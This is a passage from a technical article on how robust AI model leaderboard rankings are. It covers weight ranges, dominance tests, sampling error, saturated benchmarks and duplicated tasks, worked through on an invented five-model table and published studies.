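| 1 | 0% to 100% | 3 of 10 | −0.4 |

At r = 0.25, the bound is exact, because raising the weight on maths to 43.75% reverses both open pairs. The eight comparable pairs happen to be the same eight that are comparable under the generalised Lorenz order. A reader who rejects the preference for balance but accepts this range of weights therefore reaches the same partial order.

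For the 2004 Human Development Index, r = 0.25 lets each of the three weights range from one-quarter to one-half. Foster and colleagues found that 91.8% of the pairs among 177 countries keep their order over this range, compared with 69.8% when the weights have no limits. The bound on τ rises from 0.40 to 0.84. Pairs near the top are much less secure. In a 2012 revision with more precise data, Foster and colleagues found that 20 of the 45 pairs among the top ten have an r* of at least 0.25. The gap in rank between two countries is a poor guide to their r*. First-placed Norway has an r* of 0.86 against fourth-placed Ireland but only 0.28 against seventh-placed Japan.

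### What the smaller range leaves out

With unlimited weights, the order of two models depends on the choice of weighted mean if and only if it depends on the choice of monotonic score. This is no longer true when the range is smaller. At r = 0.05, every weighted arithmetic mean ranks the five models in the same order, with D above C, but the geometric mean puts C above D. To test a geometric mean, the 2012 revision applies the same method to the logarithms of the scores. C's lead over D then has an r* of only 0.04, so a fairly small change in the weights can reverse the order of these two models under either mean.

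Unlike dominance, the test also depends on the units each task is scored in. If the maths test were marked out of 200, B would lead A with an r* of 0.18, about three times the r* of A's earlier lead over B.

The same r can also allow very different relative increases in weight on different leaderboards. With ten equally weighted tasks and r = 0.25, a task's weight can rise from 10% to 32.5%, more than triple its published value. With fifty tasks, it can rise from 2% to 26.5%. The relative increase also varies within a leaderboard if its weights are unequal. The Artificial Analysis index gives some evaluations a weight of 5%, which could rise to 28.75% at r = 0.25, while a weight of 15% could rise to 36.25%. An analyst who reports r should therefore also report the weights it allows.

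Closer agreement between tasks doesn't always make more pairs comparable either. Foster and colleagues give an example equivalent to four models with scores of (30, 80), (100, 30), (90, 100) and (80, 120) on two tasks. Two pairs are comparable at r = 1 and four at r = 0.4. If the first two models swap their scores on the second task, they have (30, 30) and (100, 80), and the tasks agree more closely. The number of comparable pairs then rises from two to three at r = 1 but falls from four to three at r = 0.4.

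### Setting minimum and maximum weights

Seth and McGillivray set the range directly by giving each task a minimum and a maximum weight. If the published weights are equal, a minimum alone gives the same range as the shrinking method. For four tasks, a minimum of 18.75% is the same as r = 0.25, because a task can have at most 43.75% when the other three are at their minimum. Adding a maximum changes the shape of the range and usually its corners.

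Suppose each weight in the invented table must lie between 10% and 40%. There are then six corners, each giving two tasks 40% and the other two 10%. Seven pairs are comparable, one fewer than at r = 0.25, although the maximum weight is slightly lower. B and D are no longer comparable, because D is better at coding and science and leads by 72.6 to 71.2 when each of those has a weight of 40%. At r = 0.25, the shrinking method doesn't allow both weights to be that high.

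The number of corners can grow quickly, reaching 252 with ten tasks, five at each limit. The analyst can find the weights that are worst for X without listing every corner. The analyst first gives every task its minimum weight, then adds the remaining weight to the task on which X does worst against Y until that task reaches its maximum, then to the next worst, until none is left. If X still scores at least as high as Y with these weights, the pair is comparable.

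The limits can differ between tasks, as long as the minimums add up to no more than 100% and the maximums to at least 100%. Analysts can also fix some weights and vary the rest. For the Artificial Analysis index, they could keep each category at 25% and change the weights within it.

Seth and McGillivray also show what to do when a reader knows only which tasks matter more. If the order is coding, maths, science, reading, and there are no other limits on the weights, the corners are all the weight on coding, half each on coding and maths, a third each on the first three, and equal weights. D scores at least as high as C at all four corners, so the reader can now rank this pair, which wasn't possible with only a preference for balance. The reader still can't rank A and B, because B leads by 71 to 70 when coding and maths have half the weight each.

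Seth and McGillivray tested whether countries had improved on the Human Development Index when the weights on health and education could vary from 10% to 70% and the weight on income from 5% to 90%. Only 33 of 123 countries improved in all six periods between 1980 and 2013 under every set of weights within those limits. The same test could show whether a new version of a model improves on the old one.

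### Sampling the weights

A single extreme set of weights is enough to make a pair of models incomparable, even if almost every other set puts them in the same order. To measure how common such exceptions are, the analyst draws many sets of weights at random, ranks the models with each, and records how often each pair changes places. With 10,000 draws, the estimated share of sets that reverse a pair is usually within one percentage point of the true value.

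The shares for the invented table can be calculated exactly. If every set of weights that adds up to 100% is equally likely, A leads B for 62% of them, D leads C for 62%, B leads D for 74%, and A leads C for 99.93%. Dominance leaves the order of A and C undecided, as it does for A and B, even though C leads A for only about one set of weights in 1,400. On average, random weights reverse 1.07 of the ten pairs in the equal-weight ranking, which gives an average τ of 0.79.

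*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applies a sampling method called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis to the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries by their capacity in AI. The method produces a table of the probability that each country takes each place, which the paper uses to build a new ranking based on pairwise comparisons. These probabilities depend on the sampling rule and don't measure how many readers hold a given view of the weights.

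Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, measure the stability of a whole ranking. Exact stability is the share of allowed weights that reproduce it perfectly. This can be tiny even when all the alternatives are nearly identical, so they also define general stability, the average over all allowed weights of

e^(−distance),

where the user chooses how to measure the distance between the new ranking and the original. An identical ranking earns 1, and more distant ones earn less.

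In one test, they ranked 30 universities using equal weights on eight measures. Only ten of two million random sets of weights reproduced the full ranking, an exact stability of 0.000005. General stability was 0.9933 under a version of the Kendall tau distance that counts each position half as much as the one above it. The top five universities all stayed in the top five for 69.3% of the weights, and at least four of them stayed there for 98%.

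The score of 0.9933 makes the ranking look more secure than the 69.3% does. With the distance used for that score, swapping first and second place still scores 0.78, and no ranking can score below about 0.32. Someone choosing a model would learn more from the share of weights that keep the same winner, which the method can also calculate.

The choice of distance also affects how long the computation takes. To estimate a tiny exact stability, the analyst must draw weights until some reproduce the ranking. If ten models each lead on a different one of ten tasks and score zero on the rest, all 3,628,800 rankings are equally likely, so a match typically takes millions of draws. When the distance has a fixed upper limit, every draw contributes to the estimate, and the number of draws needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of models or tasks.

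Chen and Jagadish add two faster algorithms. The first sorts only the top of each sampled ranking and limits the error from ignoring the rest. This made it 1.22 to 1.98 times as fast on three sets of 500 universities. The second algorithm groups all rankings within a given distance of the original and estimates the volume of weights that produce them. It works only when those weights form a convex region, and it was 64 times as fast in one test with 50 universities.

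The results also depend on how the analyst draws the weights. Chen and Jagadish draw directions evenly from part of a sphere, which produces nearly equal weights more often than the rule used above for the invented table.

### Choosing the range before seeing the result

In their 2012 revision, Foster and colleagues interpret 1 − r as the analyst's confidence in the published weights. Seth and McGillivray object that this confidence is hard to quantify. But their own method requires agreement on the minimum and maximum weights, and they give no reason for the limits they chose for the Human Development Index.

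One way to choose r is to ask the leaderboard's intended readers what weights they would use. The smallest r that covers a reader's weights is 1 minus the lowest ratio, across tasks, of the reader's weight to the published weight. A reader who wants 40% on coding and 20% on each of the other three tasks needs r = 0.2. A reader who gives reading no weight needs r = 1, whatever their other weights are. If many readers would ignore a task, it is better to set a separate minimum and maximum for each task's weight.

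An analyst who chooses the range after calculating the ranking can support almost any conclusion. A's developer could correctly report that the entire ranking survives changes in the weights, using r = 0.05, while B's developer could use r = 0.06 and correctly report that first place depends on the weights. The analyst can prevent this by publishing the range before calculating the ranking, and by reporting r* for every pair so that readers can apply their own range. Foster and colleagues want publishers of indices to report robustness routinely, as economists report t-ratios with their estimates.

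Limits on the weights do not put equal limits on each task's influence. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a dean who averages three uncorrelated measures of staff performance with equal weights. If the first measure has seven times the variance of each of the others, it accounts for 78% of the variance in the final score, and the others account for 11% each. In the invented table, reading can separate two models by at most 1.75 points at a weight of 43.75%, while maths can separate them by 6.9 points at a weight of 18.75%. Correlation between tasks also distorts their influence and needs a separate check.

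### Weights picked to favour one contestant

An operator with a favourite can search for the weights that suit it best. Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, did this for each of the 36 countries in the OECD's Better Life Index, which covers 11 aspects of life and lets users choose the weights. Their program maximises the number of rivals that the favoured country matches or outscores. If several sets of weights achieve this maximum, it picks those that give the largest lead over the next country.

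With the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could finish first. Poland rose from 26th place under equal weights to first when safety had two-thirds of the weight and education one-third. Germany rose from 12th to first when six of the 11 aspects were used, but it led by only 0.01 points on a ten-point scale. Chile, which was weak on nearly everything, could get no higher than 21st. The best weights for a country typically used only about three aspects.

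Lorenz and colleagues suggest a minimum weight as a remedy. In the invented table, every model except E can finish first if there is no minimum. C can do so only if the minimum is below 2.6%, and D only if it is below 9.1%. A minimum of 10% therefore rules out both, but an operator could still put B first by giving maths 30% of the weight, which few readers would question. Preventing that would require a minimum of at least 23.5%, which would leave the operator almost no choice of weights.

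## Allowing for sampling error and saturated tasks

All the tests so far treat measured scores as exact, so a lead of one point on one task can make two models incomparable. In the invented table, C beats A and B only in reading, where it scores 98 against their 97 and 96. Without the reading task, dominance ranks both of them above C:

| Test | Comparable pairs with reading | Comparable pairs without reading | Bound with reading | Bound without reading |
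|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 3 | 5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Sorted scores | 4 | 6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generalised Lorenz | 8 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The Lorenz order stays the same. Reading is every model's best task, so it enters only the last running total, where the leads on the other tasks outweigh the difference in reading scores.

Sampling error matters to someone who wants to know which models are better at the skills the tasks measure, because a different set of questions would have produced slightly different scores. Someone who only wants to know how far different formulas can rearrange a published table can ignore it and take the scores as given.

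### How large the error is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the random error) is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

For two independently measured models, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). With 500 questions and scores of 97%, the standard error is 0.76 points for each model and about 1.1 points for the difference. Two equally good models would therefore differ by at least a point in over a third of comparisons, so C's lead over A is very weak evidence that C is better at reading. A one-point gap would need about 2,200 questions to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

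Models usually answer the same questions, so they can be compared more precisely question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of such a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's own score. Here that would be 0.76 points, which is still too large to distinguish a one-point lead from chance. A one-point lead is five questions out of 500. Even if C had correctly answered every question that A did and five more, chance alone would give all five to the same model one time in 16 (6.25%).

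Wang also separates two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the second, but this is often the larger one in paired comparisons. Without pairing or averaging, two models that score near 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Using both lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

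Published error bars can be too narrow. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

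Removing the reading task doesn't remove the problem of sampling error, which is larger in the middle of the scale. When two models score around 65% on 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.0 points. Without the reading task, B dominates C, but it leads in science by one point, a third of a standard error. E's three-point lead over D in maths, which keeps those two models incomparable, is about one standard error.

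Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, measured how much a ranking can change because of random variation in the models' answers alone. They had 20 models answer each of the 30 questions in four maths competitions 80 times. Even with the best ranking method they tried, rankings from a single run had an average Kendall tau of 0.78 to 0.86 with the ranking by accuracy over all 80 runs. A tau of 0.78 means that about 21 of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order. Rankings by 71 other methods using all 80 runs had an average tau of 0.93 to 0.95 with the accuracy ranking. On these tests, using one run instead of 80 usually changed the order more than changing the formula did. However, those formulas combined questions within a single competition, and formulas that combine different tasks may disagree more.

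### The effect of several saturated tasks

Suppose that model X is better than model Y on every unsaturated task, by enough that noise never reverses their order, and that the two are equally good on k saturated tasks. If their measured scores never tie, each is equally likely to score higher on any given saturated task. X still dominates Y in the measured scores only if it scores higher on all k. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the probability of this is 1/2ᵏ, which is 50% for one saturated task, about 3% for five and less than 0.1% for ten.

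Adding questions to the saturated tasks hardly helps if the models are equally good at them. It makes the measured gaps smaller, but dominance doesn't depend on their size. Exact ties would help, because X can dominate Y while tying with it on some tasks. But with 500 questions and scores around 97%, two equally good models tie only about 7% of the time, and ties become rarer as questions are added.

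The mean win rate also does not depend on the size of a lead. Across coding, maths and science, C wins 4 of its 12 comparisons (0.33) and D wins 7 (0.58). In reading, C beats all four other models and D beats only E, which brings both to an overall mean win rate of 0.50. Under the arithmetic mean, C's three-point lead over D in reading raises its score relative to D's by only 0.75 points.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models have statistically indistinguishable scores close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may separate again. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error, giving R, and calculate

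S = e^(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 text benchmarks examined, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

This count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so 500 questions count as about 22. This gives the reading task in the invented table an S of 0.62. With all 500 questions counted, S is almost zero, because C's four-point lead over E is more than three standard errors. When they counted every question, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, although the order of the benchmarks by S changed little. The formula for S also leaves out how close the scores are to the ceiling, so a high value can indicate stagnation instead of saturation.

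FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI, became saturated in 2026. GPT-5 Pro had earlier set a record of 13% on 48 problems, solving one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes that lead as not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The early and late scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026. Each remaining problem is worth more than two percentage points, so one lucky answer near the ceiling can decide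 whether a model dominates another.

A very hard test can cause similar trouble at the bottom of the scale. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open maths problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the others solved none. Any of the four tied models could still dominate another, but GPT-6 Astra's lead prevents all four from dominating it. Yet that lead could be due to chance. If two models are equally good and only one of them solves each of two problems, the same model will solve both half of the time.

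### Dropping or merging tasks

The simplest remedy is to drop a saturated task. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. An analyst should likewise set the rule for dropping tasks before seeing which pairs it affects, as with the range of weights.

Dropping a task can also discard useful information. Reading still separates C from E, and it might separate weaker models that join the leaderboard later. A rise from 97% to 98% removes a third of the errors, which could matter a lot in a medical setting. If those errors matter, the analyst needs more questions or harder ones rather than fewer tasks.

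Merging a saturated task with another keeps some of its information, but the result depends on which other task is used. If the analyst averages reading with coding or with maths, dominance decides five pairs, as it does without reading. With science, it decides only four, because C's two-point lead over B in reading outweighs B's one-point lead in science. Averaging also fixes the relative weights of the two tasks, so it excludes formulas that would weight them differently. It is easier to defend when the two tasks measure much the same thing.

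### Tolerance margins

An analyst can instead ignore small deficits. With a margin of δ points, X ranks above Y if X is no more than δ behind on any task and more than δ ahead on at least one. In the invented table, a two-point margin ranks A and B above C, giving the same five pairs as dropping the reading task. A three-point margin also ranks D above E, and a four-point margin also ranks A above D.

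The trouble is that small deficits can add up to a cycle:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 93 | 91.5 | 90 |
| Y | 90 | 93 | 91.5 |
| Z | 91.5 | 90 | 93 |

X leads Y by three points on task 1 and trails by 1.5 on each of the other tasks. Under a two-point margin, only the task 1 difference counts, so X ranks above Y. For the same reason, Y ranks above Z and Z ranks above X. All three pairs appear comparable, which would give p = 1 and a bound of 1, but no ranking is consistent with all three. The bound applies only to a partial order, so an analyst who uses a margin has to check for cycles first.

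Two other rules avoid cycles. One ranks X above Y only if X leads by at least δ on every task. If X leads Y and Y leads Z by that margin, X also leads Z by at least δ. This rule can only remove pairs from those ranked under dominance. In the invented table, a two-point margin keeps all three of those pairs, and a three-point margin removes the ranking of B above E.

The other rule caps the scores on a task before comparing them. If every reading score above 95 counts as 95, A, B, C and D tie in reading, and dominance decides five pairs. The rule can't produce cycles because it is still ordinary dominance, applied to the capped scores. The cap excludes any formula that rewards a model for going from 95 to 98, so the analyst should state it as an additional axiom. Noise can still put one of two equally good models just above the cap and the other just below it, in which case the rule treats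 their scores as different.

### Joint confidence intervals

Margins treat every task alike, although a two-point gap is about two standard errors in reading and less than one in science. Confidence intervals account for this, but the analyst has to allow for the number of comparisons. Five models form ten pairs, and comparing each pair on four tasks gives 40 differences. If each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference, two of the 40 will miss it on average.

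The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of intervals. With 40 intervals, each must extend 3.23 standard errors either side of the measured difference instead of 1.96. There is then at least a 95% chance that all 40 intervals contain their true differences.

The intervals can support one of three conclusions about a pair:

- X dominates Y if the interval for X's lead is entirely above zero on every task.
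- X and Y are incomparable if X is clearly ahead on one task and Y is clearly ahead on another.
- In all other cases, the pair is undecided.

If each task has 500 questions and the models' errors are independent, the invented table gives these results:

| Tasks | Shown comparable | Shown incomparable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Without reading | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The two incomparable pairs are A and B, and C and D. With all four tasks, the only comparable pair is C and E. C ranks above E, but only just, because its lead in reading is 3.24 standard errors. Without reading, A and B also rank above E. Dropping reading had seemed to place A and B above C as well, but those two pairs remain undecided because the leads in science are too small.

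A pair of models can be undecided without being incomparable. Two models are incomparable only if each is truly better than the other at something, and showing that takes separate evidence. For example, A leads E by 50 points in coding, 22 in maths and 25 in science. The pair is undecided because A's three-point lead in reading is only 2.3 standard errors, but that isn't evidence that E is better at reading.

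With all four tasks, the true comparable share p therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and 2p − 1 lies between −0.8 and 0.6. Counting every undecided pair as incomparable gives a safe bound of −0.8, but that bound mostly reflects a lack of data rather than disagreement between formulas. Using paired differences would narrow the range.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* describes two shortcuts for comparing classifiers on several quality measures. The "all-test" ranks X above Y only if X is significantly better on every measure. Its false positive rate is far below the nominal error rate, but it misses many true differences. The "one-test" requires X to be significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none, and its error rate exceeds the nominal one. Because the one-test tolerates any deficit that isn't significant, it can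 produce the same kind of cycle as a tolerance margin.

### Tests of stochastic dominance

Nitsure and colleagues test the null hypothesis that model X does not dominate model Y, so a significant result is evidence for dominance. Exact dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample because it has to hold at every point of the two models' score distributions, so they test for "almost" dominance. They square the gap between the two distributions' curves at each point, add up the squares where Y is ahead, and divide by the total for all points. This violation ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. X almost dominates Y if the ratio is below a threshold, and they tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4.

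They estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs. With many models, it is hard to find one threshold that gives a consistent order, so they also rank models by their average violation ratio against all the others. This needs no threshold, but the order of two models can depend on which others are included, as with a mean win rate.

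*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) tests several metrics together instead of first merging them into one number, which accounts for how the metrics depend on one another.

*Statistical Comparisons* tests the null hypothesis that Y dominates X, which includes the case where they perform identically. According to the paper, the null hypothesis that X does not dominate Y would be preferable, but the test statistic's behaviour under it is hard to analyse. Rejecting the hypothesis that Y dominates X does not strictly prove that X dominates Y, because the two could still be incomparable.

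The test works as follows:

1. Consider every utility function (a rule for valuing results) that fits what the analyst knows about the quality measures, and find the one least favourable to X. X's average advantage over Y under that function is the test statistic.
2. Pool the two models' results, divide them at random into two new groups of the same size, and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this many times.
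3. Reject the null hypothesis if the original statistic is larger than 95% of the reshuffled ones.

The analyst can also set a minimum value δ to exclude utility functions that give almost no value to some improvements. Unlike a tolerance margin, this can't create a cycle, because it only reduces the number of functions that have to agree.

The paper applied the test to eight classifiers on 16 data sets, with three quality measures. With δ = 0, one pair was significant on its own and none after correction for multiple testing. With δ = 0.00001, the paper reports 11 pairs as significant across the whole set of comparisons. But eight classifiers give 56 ordered pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require the original statistic to exceed more than 99.91% of the reshuffled ones. Only four of the 11 pairs meet that standard, and in all four the lower-ranked classifier is CART, a simple decision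 tree.

This test treats the data sets as a random sample, so its power depends on the number of tasks, not on the number of questions in each. With the four tasks in the invented table, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight pooled results into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%. The correction for 20 ordered pairs requires a p-value of at most 0.25%, so no difference between two of the five models could be significant, whatever their scores. The test would need at least six tasks before any difference could be significant.

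### How often close ranks support a winner

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, September 2026) examined several leaderboards for AI agents, which are models combined with tools and control software. For the three leaderboards with detailed records, Huang tested whether the data supported a winner in each pair of agents. To count as the winner, an agent had to lead by at least two percentage points, and the 95% interval for its lead had to exclude zero. Huang labelled a pair "underpowered" if it failed either condition, "target-sensitive" if the conclusion depended on the mix of tasks, and "stable" if it passed all the checks.

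SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. Huang compared the ten highest-ranked submissions, giving every repository equal weight. Of the 45 pairs, five were stable, one was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. The intervals behind these classifications did not allow for multiple comparisons. If all ten submissions were equally good, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance. When Huang used joint intervals covering all 45 pairs, none excluded zero.

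Part of this uncertainty comes from the equal weighting, which gives small repositories as much influence as large ones. One submission solved 78.8% of the problems, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 points either side by the ordinary formula. Under equal weighting, it scored 78.0%, with an interval about twice as wide, from 69.4% to 84.6%. Comparing submissions on the original mix of problems might therefore settle a few more pairs, but large repositories would then count for more than small ones.

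On AgentRewardBench, which tests agents that use websites, four of six pairs were stable. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, all six were underpowered. The choice of judge also changed which model ranked first on AgentRewardBench, and a larger sample can't correct that kind of error. Human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, but labels from an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, put GPT-4o first.

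When a comparison is "underpowered", one agent may still be better than the other. More data wouldn't necessarily find a winner, though, because a precisely measured lead of one point would still fall short of Huang's two-point margin. The results also don't show how many pairs are incomparable in the sense used here, because Huang compared one aggregate score per agent. Dominance across all 12 repositories would require an agent to do at least as well as the other on each one, and each of those comparisons would use far fewer problems.

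## Checking for correlated and duplicated tasks

When tasks rank models in similar orders, more pairs of models are comparable. If ten tasks ranked models independently at random, only one pair in 512 would appear in the same order on all ten. If the ten tasks instead tested two unrelated skills, with five tasks giving identical results for each skill, half of all pairs would appear in the same order on all ten.

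A high comparable share p can therefore have two explanations. The tasks may measure different skills that the same models tend to be good at, in which case the ranking really does depend little on the formula. But the suite may also test one skill repeatedly, and then the agreement is no evidence about other skills.

In 1991, Mark McGillivray criticised the Human Development Index as redundant because its components were highly correlated with the whole index and ranked countries in much the same way. Foster and colleagues, with McGillivray as a co-author, later found that this correlation makes the ranking robust to changes in the weights. They note the apparent contradiction in treating the correlation as both a fault and a strength, and leave it to future research.

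### Counting maths twice

Suppose a leaderboard adds an exact copy of the maths task to the invented table. Dominance still decides three pairs, because a model that leads in maths also leads on the copy. But the weight of maths in the arithmetic mean rises from 25% to 40%, which changes the ranking from A, B, D, C, E to B, A, C, D, E.

The generalised Lorenz order changes too. The running totals are now:

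| Model | Lowest | Lowest two | Lowest three | Lowest four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 120 | 190 | 270 | 367 |
| B | 66 | 136 | 208 | 280 | 376 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 160 | 225 | 323 |
| D | 35 | 70 | 144 | 219 | 314 |
| E | 30 | 68 | 106 | 151 | 245 |

The models are in the order B, A, C, D, E in every column, so all ten pairs are comparable. The share of comparable pairs rises from 0.8 to 1, and the bound on Kendall tau rises from 0.6 to 1. The test now certifies a complete ranking, although the copy adds no information about any model. B ranks above A only because its 12-point lead in maths counts twice. The mistake is to apply the symmetry axiom to columns without checking what they measure.

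Copying coding, science or reading instead would leave the same eight pairs comparable. Maths has a different effect because it is the task on which B leads A and C leads D. Copying a task can also make a comparable pair incomparable. The sorted-score test originally ranked D above E, but with two maths columns, E's second-worst score is 38 and D's is 35, so the test no longer ranks them. A third maths column would make the pair incomparable under the Lorenz order too, because E's three lowest scores would add up to 106 and D's to 105.

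### Separate tests of the same skill

Now suppose the leaderboard adds a new maths test with different questions, and every model gets the same score as before. If each test has 500 questions, the standard error of B's lead over A in maths falls from 3.0 points with one test to 2.1 with two. If the new test were a copy of the first, the standard error would stay at 3.0. In a simulation that kept the total weight of each skill fixed, Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, also found that adding copies left the estimation error unchanged, while adding independent measurements reduced it.

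However, the new test would give the same running totals as the copy, so the Lorenz order would again decide all ten pairs. The new test is good evidence that B is better at maths, but it is no reason to count maths twice, because the number of tests of a skill need not determine how much weight the skill gets.

Under dominance, repeated tests of one skill tend to have the opposite effect, because random errors can make pairs of models incomparable, as they do on saturated tasks.

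### Keeping the total weight fixed

Foster and colleagues' Theorem 5 shows that copying a task in a weighted mean doesn't change the comparable share at any r if the copies together have the same weight as the original. Here r sets how far the weights can move from their published values. Their example is copying the education component of the Human Development Index. Giving all four components a weight of one-quarter would probably change the ranking, because education would count for half. If the two education components have one-sixth each, all the comparisons stay the same.

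Splitting a task's weight among copies of it, equally or not, leaves every model's score unchanged under the published weights and at each existing corner of the range. Moving weight to a copy of education has the same effect as moving it to education itself, so the extra corner repeats a check the analyst has already made.

In the invented table, duplicating the maths task and giving all five columns 20% each reverses two pairs. B then leads A with an r* (the largest r at which a pair keeps its order) of 0.15, and C leads D with an r* of 0.11. Before the duplication, A led B with an r* of 0.06, and D led C with an r* of 0.09, so the new order looks more secure than the old one. Giving the two maths columns 12.5% each and the other three tasks 25% each restores the original ranking and every pair's r*.

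The theorem also shows that adding tasks does not by itself reduce p. Foster and colleagues point out that expanding the six-component Environmental Performance Index to ten components by copying existing ones would leave its p at 4.2%. In the real ten-component version, p is 1.5% because the components disagree more.

The Lorenz test can also use fixed weights. The analyst sorts each model's scores from worst to best, plots the running total of weight times score against the running total of weight, and compares two models' curves at every point where either one bends. With a weight of 12.5% on each maths column, the curves are the same as in the original table, so the test again decides eight pairs.

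### How much overlap real suites have

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure overlap with an effective dimension. They subtract each task's average from its scores and split the remaining variation between models into uncorrelated components. If these components account for shares λ₁, λ₂, … of the variance, the effective dimension is

1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio equals 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance, and K if K components have equal shares. For two tasks with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, it is 2/(1 + ρ²), which gives 2 for uncorrelated tasks, 1.6 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.04 for 0.96.

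The six benchmark scores on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had an effective dimension of only 1.66 across 4,576 models. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02, whereas removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changed it by 0.30.

Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ranking even though the task adds almost no independent information. The new ranking had a Kendall tau of 0.946 with the original, so about 2.7% of model pairs changed order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leading model fell to fourth. Including such a task can decide which model ranks first because it gives extra weight to the skill it tests.

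The effective dimension is a screening tool, and Sha and Zhao warn against reading it as a count of distinct abilities. It is 1.60 for the invented table, and copying maths raises it to 1.74, because maths then accounts for more of the variance and the components become more equal. Sha and Zhao also divide it by the number of tasks. This ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.35 when maths is copied, which better reflects the duplication. Tasks whose scores vary little also have little effect on the effective dimension, even when they affect the ranking. Reading accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in the invented table, but it is the only reason that neither A nor B dominates C.

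Overlap is also common in benchmarks for robots and spatial reasoning. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected scores for 51 models on 12 such benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.487, but two pairs were close substitutes, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. Replacing each of these pairs with its average moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places in the ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places, and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine.

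About half of the overlap in that audit came from some models being better overall, and less than half came from near-copies. One component explained 55.2% of the variance, and it closely matched the models' general ability with images and text, measured on nine other benchmarks. Removing the effect of this ability cut the average correlation to 0.250.

Studies that predict missing scores reach a similar conclusion. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one column per benchmark family, so that near-copies could not make the scores look more correlated. Two factors still explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks those models shared. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That error is small enough to place a model roughly, but many pairs of models differ by less, so such predictions cannot reliably show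 whether one model dominates another.

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 54 benchmarks for AI agents and found that a single factor explained most of the variation. They selected 12 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of the 12. Some specialised benchmarks, such as FinanceAgent, were hard to predict from the rest. But they tested only eight models, each with two kinds of control software, and with so few models, some high correlations will arise by chance.

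Tasks with similar content don't always produce similar rankings. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares the two kinds of similarity for 23 cybersecurity tasks and ten models and reports a correlation of 0.516, so content similarity accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how well tasks' rankings agreed. Some tasks with very different questions produced similar rankings, while the rankings from two tasks about identifying who carried out an attack agreed only weakly.

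### Correlation among the strongest models

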